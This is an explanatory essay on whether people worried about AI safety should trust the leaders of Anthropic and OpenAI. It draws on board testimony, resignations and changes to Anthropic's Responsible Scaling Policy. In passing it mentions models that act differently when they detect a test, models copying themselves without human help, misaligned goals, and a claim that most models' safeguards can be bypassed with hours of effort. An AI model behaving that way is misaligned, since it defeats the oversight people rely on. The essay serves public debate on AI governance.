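# Should people concerned about AI safety defer to the judgment of frontier lab leaders?

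## What it means to defer, and the arguments for and against

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable AI models. The leaders of two such labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, have said publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity, and both companies continue to build it. These leaders ask the public to believe that a given model is safe enough to release, that careful companies should be at the frontier, and that they would hold back if the danger grew too great. Deference means adopting someone's judgment because it is theirs, without being able to check the reasons. People who worry about AI disagree about how far to defer to these leaders, and the disagreement sharpened in autumn 2026.

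OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is run by Sam Altman, its chief executive. The board dismissed him in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario Amodei, now chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now president. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Anthropic's founders therefore started the company after refusing to defer to the leaders of a frontier lab. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees. It listed its shares in November 2026 and was valued at $1.76 trillion at the first day's close, but its value has since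 settled closer to $1 trillion.

The people who face this question are mostly lab staff, job seekers, funders and policy advocates. Many come from AI safety research or from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and they argue with one another on the websites LessWrong and the EA Forum. This community was among Anthropic's closest allies for most of the company's history, but some prominent members broke with it before the share listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

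People often defer in ordinary settings. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) recalls having lunch at the company's office while he was choosing between its job offer and a short contract at OpenAI. Vendrov remarked that government would do nothing about AI until far too late. A co-founder replied that serious people in Washington were watching closely, that he spoke to them regularly, and that they trusted him. Vendrov writes that, in retrospect, this was the moment he decided to join. He is recounting the dialogue from memory years later, but his situation was typical in that the claim mattered to his decision and he had no obvious way to check it.

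### Facts, strategy and future conduct

A person can defer to a lab leader about facts, about strategy or about future conduct, and the grounds for doing so differ.

Questions of fact include whether a particular model could help someone build a biological weapon and whether it behaves differently when it detects a test. The company holds most of the evidence, but an outsider with enough access could check it, so both companies' arrangements with embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access similar to an employee's) are very important to the argument.

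The strategic question is whether the world is better off with a careful company at the frontier. Anthropic's answer is the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains that a company that builds AI carefully can influence its rivals to adopt safer practices in several ways. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its published analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Good practices also attract recruits. Amodei asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he writes that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He distinguishes this strategy from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He also admits that Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but that leading speeds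 up the whole field.

Leaders have less of an advantage here than on facts. Outsiders can partly see how rivals, recruits and governments respond to Anthropic. The rest is a forecast about politics and markets, on which an AI company's chief executive has no special authority. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

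The question about future conduct is what the leaders will do when safety becomes expensive. Amodei calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says he believes that safe AI is possible, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic tried to make this sort of promise more definite in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023. The policy describes dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company should have in place for models that reach them. The original version rested on if-then commitments, promises to take a set step if a model crossed a stated threshold. Anthropic was to pause if a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready. In 2026 the company removed its commitment to pause even if its rivals carried on.

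Some LessWrong writers regard "trusting Anthropic" as a category mistake. Anthropic consists of executives, staff, directors, investors, the trustees who elect most of its board, and others, all of whom influence different decisions. Someone might reasonably trust one researcher's account of an experiment and distrust the company's lobbying. The reply is that companies do make decisions as companies, and outsiders can ask whether those decisions match what the company announced. Both points seem right, so it makes sense to ask who is making each claim. But the question of whether to trust the company's future conduct remains, because a promise to pause is made by the company, whoever is running it.

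### The case for deference

Lab leaders know things that outsiders do not, because they see unreleased models and internal test results and take part in talks with governments. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes the lineage of a lab's base models, and the rate at which they improve, as some of the most closely guarded information in the industry. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning in the summer of 2026. Outsiders must estimate how near the danger is largely without this information.

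Knowing enough to overrule the leaders also takes time. A safety researcher at a lab spends the working day on research and may know little about the details of, say, a state bill that the company opposes. Forming a well-founded opinion of the bill could take weeks. Pressure from people who have not done that work may push the company towards a worse decision. Some defenders of deference add that Anthropic's leaders have at times gone against what safety-minded staff would have wanted and turned out to be right. Their example is the decision to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, which does little to persuade critics because they dispute that decision.

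Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, gives a fuller account of how a demand on the labs could backfire. "SURA" is his label for the view that a safety-minded company must stop unilaterally and raise awareness, whatever its rivals do. Alexander prefers a global pause (Plan A). If nobody can arrange one in time, he wants the companies that take the danger seriously to pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts (Plan C). They would use that time for alignment research, with the help of AI systems close to superintelligence, and release the result just before a less careful company catches up. He argues that campaigners who persuade the careful companies to quit early would destroy this fallback and gain little or nothing towards a global pause. But Plan C works only if the leading companies use their lead for safety, and Alexander lists ensuring this among the plan's requirements.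 His argument is a reason not to demand that careful companies stop unilaterally, but it isn't a reason to trust the labs' promises.

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, and now works at Anthropic. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2025 for the podcast *80,000 Hours*, Karnofsky thinks humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible, yet puts the odds of a good outcome at roughly even. He doesn't think everyone in the industry wants to slow down but feels forced to race. If many competitors simply want to win, one company's departure would do little to slow the others. He thinks a frontier lab that stays can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and gather data on what advanced AI can do. He also thinks Anthropic is managing to race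 while keeping safety first, though he calls this a "thin line". Karnofsky is describing his own employer's strategy, but readers can assess most of these claims without relying on his word.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had led a research team at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic to help design the document that sets out Claude's intended character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he judged that the company does more good than harm in expectation, because he thought it unusually likely to do useful things that only frontier labs are well placed to do, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting suitable regulation. He was less sure of this than he would like, but his choice did not depend on this judgment, since he thinks a person can do good safety work inside a company that does harm overall.

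Carlsmith lists many reservations about joining Anthropic. The company already employs many of the field's safety researchers, which encourages group-think and may make people reluctant to criticise it. Working there could distort what he says and what he believes, and equity could make him less willing to hurt the company's sales. He also feared that joining would signal more endorsement than he intended and so promote "wrongful amounts of trust", and he published his reasons partly to prevent that.

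Carlsmith believed he was substantially more worried about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) than the typical Anthropic leader or employee. If the company found ambiguous evidence that a model was misaligned, its leaders could report that evidence honestly and still go ahead where Carlsmith would stop. Someone who defers to them therefore accepts their tolerance for risk as well as their knowledge.

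Lab leaders' sacrifices for safety are also evidence of their motives, because someone who didn't care about safety would not make them. Zarkesh, though now a critic, gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for bringing in embedded evaluators, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Zarkesh also credits OpenAI for publishing figures on how well its base models predict text, with no assurance that competitors would do the same, but notes that OpenAI may also expect to benefit if the industry adopts a speed limit based on those figures. Such acts are decent evidence that the leaders care about safety, but weaker evidence that they judge it correctly.

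### The case against

Critics first point to financial incentives. Andy Matuschak, in his notes *Anthropic*, found that the company's early statement *Core Views on AI Safety* did not discuss the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom stand to gain from moving faster. On LessWrong, a reader of Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he felt comfortable taking any equity when his work might lead him to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford a fall in the shares, but that some risk remained. Vendrov remembers a recruiter inviting him to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as all the co-founders had. Such a pledge weakens the motive of personal enrichment, but the donor still has a reason to want the shares to rise, because there would be more to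 give.

Rivalry may distort judgment even among people who don't care about money. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that their sincerity led to the problem. If staff think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise on safety becomes easier to justify. The company also has a reason to think badly of its competitors, because a more charitable view of OpenAI would weaken its own case for racing. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and now favours pushing towards AI that improves itself. A defender could say that Anthropic was right to change its strategy as circumstances changed, and it is hard to tell from outside whether that or rivalry explains the shift.

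Agreement among a company's employees is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who reject Anthropic's strategy tend not to apply, and some who come to reject it leave. Those who stay hear the same case repeatedly. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), a digest of a Washington Post article, describes Amodei leading the workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that staff jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". Zarkesh recognized the extent of their own motivated reasoning only after leaving. If 5,000 people joined partly because they already agreed with the founders, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 5,000 independent opinions. Agreement among critics calls for the same caution, since they gather on a few forums and read one another's work.

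Outsiders also cannot check many of the claims the strategy depends on. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, making this complaint some years ago. He summed up Anthropic's plan as doing capabilities research to win a seat at the table and then being more careful than everyone else there. He did not think the plan was doomed, "but man does it rely on trusting Anthropic's leadership".

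*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long LessWrong post from late November 2026, infers the company's plan from its behaviour instead of relying on its own descriptions. On this reading, Anthropic means to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause there and use up its lead on alignment research, and then complete the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. Finally, it would gamble on a "pivotal act", a single intervention that decides how the transition to advanced AI turns out.

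CA23 calls this deeply flawed but concedes six points first:

- Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to reach, and this is one of very few plans that anyone has laid out in full.
- If the risk of misalignment is negligible, the strategy might be the best available.
- People today are not especially moral, which gives Anthropic a plausible motive for gathering power.
- Anthropic's models are less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways.
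- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The last concession is useful support for the race to the top because it comes from an opponent. The second shows that much of the disagreement is about how likely misalignment is, since someone who thinks it unlikely has little reason to object to the plan.

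CA23 first objects that, as things stand, Anthropic will have a lead of less than a month. Alexander's illustrations of Plan C are based on leads of two months and six months. If CA23 is right, Anthropic's leaders could keep their word and still have time for very little safety research, so trusting their character would not be enough to make the plan work.

Other critics doubt that being safer than the competition is enough. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because one could do it more safely than others, but argues that anyone who tries must do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice. Amodei partly attempts this in his essay by proposing laws that would limit the speed of AI development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, points out that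 a company can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment". Knowing which lab is better may be enough for a job seeker choosing between two of them, but it is not enough for someone deciding whether to believe that a model is safe.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an observer thinks a new model is 80% likely to be safe, and the company's leader then announces that it is. This leader calls about 95% of safe models safe, but also about 70% of unsafe ones, whether from optimism, commercial pressure or honest error.

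Out of 100 such models, 80 would be safe, and the leader would call 76 of those safe. The leader would also call 14 of the 20 unsafe models safe. Of the 90 models the leader approves, 76 would be safe, or about 84%. The leader's approval would therefore raise an observer's confidence that a model is safe from 80% to about 84%.

Suppose an outside evaluator instead calls 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones "safe". Out of 80 safe models and 20 unsafe ones, the evaluator would approve 72 safe models and 4 unsafe ones, so about 95% of the approved models would be safe.

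| Speaker | Says "safe" of a safe model | Says "safe" of an unsafe model | Chance of safety after "safe" | Chance of safety if the speaker declines to say "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 95% | 70% | 84% | 40% |
| Evaluator | 90% | 20% | 95% | 33% |

The evaluator is slightly worse than the leader at recognising safe models, but the evaluator's assurance that a model is safe is stronger evidence. Its strength depends on how often the speaker calls safe models safe, divided by how often they call unsafe models safe. This ratio is about 1.4 for the leader and 4.5 for the evaluator. A leader who knew everything about the model but would call it safe regardless would have a ratio of 1, and the listener would learn nothing from the announcement. Private information is the main argument for deference, but it helps the listener only if the leader would say something different about an unsafe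 model.

The last column gives a reason to take leaders seriously when they warn of danger. This leader rarely withholds approval from a safe model, so a refusal cuts the observer's estimate in half, almost as far as the evaluator's refusal would. Warnings are weaker evidence if they are good for business. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy for cynics who think they are, noting that Anthropic declared its Mythos Preview model too dangerous for public release and two months later released a version with guardrails. But the guardrails may have made the model safe enough to release.

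Defenders and critics of the labs would mostly disagree about the 70%. If that figure were 35%, hearing the leader say "safe" would raise the estimate to about 92%, and if it were 10%, to about 97%. A history of saying "not safe" when it cost the company money could lower the figure, provided outsiders can confirm the cost. So could a definition of "unsafe" that the company fixes before testing and cannot loosen once a model comes close to it. Publishing the reasoning also helps. Carlsmith recalls that his old team at Open Philanthropy wrote for a thoughtful reader who did not trust them, so that this reader could follow the argument, spot-check it and find the mistakes. A leader also has more reason to be careful if someone with full access is free to contradict the announcement in public.

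None of this applies neatly to strategy, where the leaders are making one large bet and there won't be a hundred outcomes to judge them by. The comparable figure for future conduct is how often a company keeps its safety commitments once they hurt its business.

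## What directors and employees have said about the leaders

Directors and employees can see how a leader behaves when safety conflicts with business, which outsiders rarely can. The fullest such testimony is about OpenAI, because its board dismissed its chief executive and lawyers later questioned several of the people involved under oath.

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the non-profit's board kept control. The directors' duty was to the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking) benefits everyone. The independent directors held no shares. On 17 November 2023, the board announced that Altman was leaving and wrote that he "was not consistently candid" with it, which had hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). It gave no examples. The company reinstated him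 four days later. According to *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023), Adam D'Angelo was the only director from before the crisis who sat on the new board.

### Toner's account of the dismissal

Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, was one of the four directors who dismissed Altman. She gave her first long account in May 2024 on a podcast, *The TED AI Show*. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, quotes her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events at the company and sometimes lied outright. On the podcast she gave these examples:

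- The directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.
- Altman did not tell them that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he described himself as an independent director.
- On several occasions he gave them false information about the company's formal safety processes.
- In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that was kinder to Anthropic's approach to safety than to OpenAI's. Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

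The examples about ChatGPT and the fund are accusations of withholding information, not of lying. OpenAI launched ChatGPT quietly, and few people foresaw how much it would matter, so Altman could have failed to mention it without meaning to deceive anyone. The example about safety processes matters most here. Although Altman was the board's main source of information about the company, the directors had far more access than the public does. Toner said that Altman had an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident, and that the four directors took years to conclude that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us".

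Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four, argued in *The Economist* that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, and that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". This conclusion goes further than their evidence about Altman's candour, since a chief executive can mislead a board for reasons unrelated to profit. The events after his dismissal support them better. The board used its legal power to remove Altman, but it could not keep him out against opposition from staff and from Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion.

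### The staff's support and the company's review

Hundreds of employees signed an open letter asking for Altman's return, as Fortune (2024) reported. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, later put the share at over 95%. Many of them must have known Altman well from working for him, but the letter is weaker evidence in his favour than that share suggests, because a signature seems mainly to show that the signatory wanted OpenAI to survive. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, signed even though he had accused Altman of lying and was one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him. He later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. Toner also said that staff were afraid of retaliation.

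The board made this worse by explaining itself badly. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, thought the directors meant well and made a wrong but not unreasonable decision. In his view, they then owed everyone with a stake in the company a clear explanation and never gave one.

OpenAI then commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. According to a December update from OpenAI (2023), Taylor and Larry Summers, who had both joined the board when Altman returned, chose the lawyers and oversaw their work. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings (OODA Loop, 2024).

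In that summary, OpenAI says the board dismissed Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale criticised the old board for acting hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that the board had accurately stated its reasons and acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

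The finding about safety, which Altman's defenders often cite, concerns only why the directors acted. A board can lose trust in a chief executive because of what he told it about safety processes, even if it doesn't think any product is dangerous. The summary doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors, and poor conduct by a chief executive doesn't always require dismissal. When Toner went public, Taylor replied by citing the review and the staff's support for Altman, but he did not dispute her specific claims.

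The new board unanimously endorsed Altman after the review. Its members included D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him. Of the other three directors who had voted for the dismissal, Toner and McCauley stood by the decision, while Sutskever said he regretted his part in it.

### Testimony under oath

Fortune (2025) reported that Sutskever and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had both questioned whether Altman was suited to his role. In spring 2026 they testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, alleged that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its charitable purpose.

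Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a memo to the board in 2023 describing a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for roughly a year before Altman's dismissal. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was sometimes deceptive with her. Yet she had wanted him to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify their decision more fully (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

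Part of Murati's evidence concerned safety at OpenAI, where an internal board reviewed new models before release. She said Altman had incorrectly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip this review. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. This is only one incident, but a false assurance of this kind should worry anyone who relies on a leader's word about safety.

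Toner repeated her claim about ChatGPT in court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had expressed extreme concern about the lack of communication over the release. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, which makes her support for Toner less independent. A former member of OpenAI's safety team also testified that she had seen the company drift from its mission, according to Swift's *OpenAI CEO's integrity challenged in US trial over charitable breach claims* (2026).

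Altman denied the main charge, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and referring to "misunderstandings" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). When Musk's lawyer told him that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy and asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered, "I do not think so," according to DW. *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that Altman conceded there had been times in his life when he did not tell the truth, though most people would have to concede the same.

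The jury sided with OpenAI. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Those claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so we can't infer from the verdict whether Altman deceived his directors in 2023.

Many of the witnesses had interests in the dispute. Musk's lawyers were trying to discredit Altman, and OpenAI argued that Musk had sued to damage a competitor. Murati now runs an AI startup too. But she and Sutskever had both supported Altman's return, so it is hard to dismiss their testimony as personal hostility. It is a good reason to give less weight to Altman's unsupported assurances, but it has much less bearing on results that OpenAI publishes in enough detail for others to check.

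### Leike's resignation and the exit agreements

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team responsible for ensuring that humans could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that management would not give his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Brockman replied publicly, thanking Leike and setting out the company's overall strategy.

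Leike's frustration alone would not show much, because heads of research teams often want more resources than they get. His complaint about a broken promise is more useful, because others can compare what OpenAI promised with what it delivered. He joined Anthropic the same month, which suggests that he objected to OpenAI's priorities rather than to frontier labs in general. However, he had not yet worked inside Anthropic when he made that choice.

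Few other departing employees criticised OpenAI at the time, probably because of a non-disparagement clause in its exit papers. The news site Vox soon reported that former employees who broke the clause could lose equity they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote that he had signed the agreement only to keep his equity, and that it also forbade him to disclose that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former safety researcher, gave up his equity to remain free to speak.

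Kokotajlo's refusal is good evidence that he believed his criticisms, because someone who didn't believe them would not have accepted the loss that came with refusing. It can't show that the criticisms were correct.

Altman confirmed that the clause existed. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that it would not do so if people declined to sign, and that the provision should never have been in any document. Hetzner reports that Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. If that is true, he was not dishonest on this point, but he did not know how his own company was silencing critics. Either way, the lack of complaints from former OpenAI staff before May 2024 was poor evidence that they were satisfied.

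### Coxon's resignation

Anthropic had largely avoided this kind of public rebuke until September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned and announced that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

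Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes him saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thinks Anthropic's staff understand the danger but race anyway because they believe no rival would be as responsible. He did not call the safety work at either company fake. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he considers this work inadequate given the pressure to compete and believes private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

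The Associated Press reports in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that Coxon insisted the fear was not a marketing stunt. He had little to gain from saying so. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, with the share listing approaching. He still held equity in OpenAI, which in principle gave him a reason to hurt Anthropic, its main rival, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly.

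He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". This admission makes him more credible, but it also makes his charge against Anthropic largely a prediction. He can still be right that the company is gambling. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, a company could follow all its own procedures and still take an enormous risk by building one.

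Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this. He wrote that people at the company really do believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. According to Stanciuc, he also wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" but does not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to find one.

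Hubinger is well placed to know whether such a plan exists, and denying it weeks before a share listing did not serve his employer's interest, so his denial should carry a lot of weight. His belief that the company is trying its best is weaker evidence, since most people who stay at a company think well of it. But the two statements are consistent, and together they show why good motives are not enough. Someone could accept everything Hubinger wrote about Anthropic's intentions and still have no reason to believe its leaders if they announced that a superintelligent model was safe.

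Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, also responded, in a personal capacity. He wrote that researchers have only methods that can "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour, and that more senior employees are more worried. If he is right, the leaders have noticed the danger and decided that going ahead is better than leaving frontier development to others. Outsiders can dispute that strategic judgment.

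### Zarkesh on altruism and rivalry

In the November letter to former colleagues, Zarkesh argues that this judgment has become too easy for Anthropic to make. Zarkesh gradually became disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked falling behind. A sincere altruist can see staying ahead as a duty, and so may miss a conflict between profit and safety that a manager who cares only about money might notice.

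Zarkesh applies this to the talks between companies about slowing down. Any rule limiting the speed of AI development would favour some companies over others and be open to reasonable objections. Anthropic could therefore always find a respectable argument against a rule that would take away its lead, and its leaders might struggle to tell whether they were motivated by the argument or by the lead. Zarkesh thinks the rivalry has already done harm by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google to pursue self-improving AI and making cooperation between companies and countries harder.

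The evidence for that last claim is thin. Zarkesh regards OpenAI's publication of figures on its base models as a real gesture of goodwill, and complains that Amodei dismissed it in one sentence, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site that relayed a Business Insider report on the letter. One dismissive sentence does not show that Anthropic would refuse a fair agreement. Zarkesh also ran research infrastructure, a job that would not have given any special view of talks with rivals. But Coxon had a similar impression after working at both companies, and told Mills that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China.

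Anthropic's founders could reply that they distrust Altman for good reason. They worked at OpenAI, and people who worked closely with him there have since questioned his honesty in sworn testimony. Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has historical causes. The distrust may be accurate as well as convenient. Zarkesh urges former colleagues to talk more with people at other companies, and wants Amodei and Altman to talk more to each other.

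In the letter, Zarkesh praises Anthropic for the recent sacrifices described earlier, its alignment research, setting precedents on transparency, working with politicians on regulation and making the public more aware of the risks. Zarkesh is also confident that Amodei is driven by "an immense care for the world". A critic has little reason to invent such praise, so it is better evidence of good motives than the same words from a company spokesman. But one reason Zarkesh left was a loss of confidence that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence.

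### Leavers and stayers

The public hears from an unrepresentative group of former employees. People who leave because they are bored, or to start a company, seldom write open letters, and dramatic resignations get far more attention than contented departures. Coxon's post had over 100 million views, and an employee's post about why they stayed would probably get far fewer.

Those who stay are no more representative, and most of them have more money at stake. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Achiam, who testified for OpenAI in the Musk trial, acknowledged under cross-examination that his shares were worth more than $10 million. An employee in that position has a strong reason to want the chief executive's reputation to survive, though that doesn't make his evidence false, and his criticism of the old board was measured. At Anthropic, Carlsmith and Karnofsky have published longer defences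 of working there than Hubinger's. Both argue mainly from what a careful company at the frontier can achieve, and neither asks readers to take the leaders' word that a model is safe.

Employees may stay at a lab without approving of its leadership. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, according to Nolan.

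Being an insider helps with some questions more than others. Murati could know what Altman told her about a safety review, and Hubinger can know whether Anthropic has an alignment plan. Employees have less of an advantage on questions of strategy, as do their leaders. Coxon and Hubinger had seen the same company from the inside and agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger stayed.

Former colleagues accuse Altman of deceiving people, while Coxon and Zarkesh mainly accuse Anthropic of misjudging what the race justifies, and neither accuses Amodei of lying. That difference favours Anthropic's leaders on honesty. But much of the evidence about Altman became public only because a board dismissed him and a lawsuit later forced his former colleagues to testify. Amodei has not faced such a trial, and Zarkesh notes that few people leave Anthropic, so fewer people who know its leaders well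 have had occasion to speak.

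## Which safety commitments the companies kept, changed or dropped

Anyone can compare a company's published promises with its later actions without having to judge whether a witness is honest. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a good place to start because the company publishes a log of changes with each new version.

### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2025

In the first RSP, Anthropic (2023) sorted AI models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. Each level had its own security measures and conditions for release. If Anthropic's models became too capable for its safeguards, the company would "pause the scaling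 and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Anthropic promised to test for dangerous capabilities whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and every three months. It designed the tests to give a warning early enough to stop training before a model became dangerous. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would halt training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was real, it would resume training only once the safeguards were in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

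Under this version, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening the policy in response to rivals' behaviour only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic wrote that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the pause was perhaps its most notable feature. But the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

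Version 2, from October 2024, had a much wider exception. Under the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge this risk and press the US government to regulate. The exception was in a footnote, while the opening page still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI added a similar exception to its safety framework in April 2025.

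Anthropic also loosened some details. In version 2 it doubled the interval between full assessments to six months, saying the shorter cycle had led teams to test often rather than well. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from outside users. That may be right, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic first put ASL-3 safeguards into effect that month.

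Still, Anthropic did apply the stricter safeguards once it could no longer show that its models were below the threshold for biological weapons, even though it had no proof that the danger was real. This is the clearest case of Anthropic keeping an if-then commitment. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the RSP. But Habryka guesses that someone could get past the protections of almost any model with about ten hours' work, though he admits he has spent only about five hours thinking about the question.

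### What version 3 removed and added

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026. In the new text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It removed:

- the commitment to pause, whatever rivals did, if it could not keep risks acceptably low
- the commitment to protect its most dangerous future models from theft by states, which is now a recommendation to the industry
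- the threshold for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher, at which Anthropic had to explain how it had contained the risk from misaligned models
- radiological and nuclear weapons as risk categories, along with cyber operations, which it had only listed for further study.

It added:

- a risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks
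- a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company grades itself on and says are not "hard commitments"
- a requirement that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the danger from rivals' models
- promises that depend on what competitors do.

That last group still includes a conditional pause. It applies to "highly capable" models, for now those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor near that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them, delaying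 if necessary.

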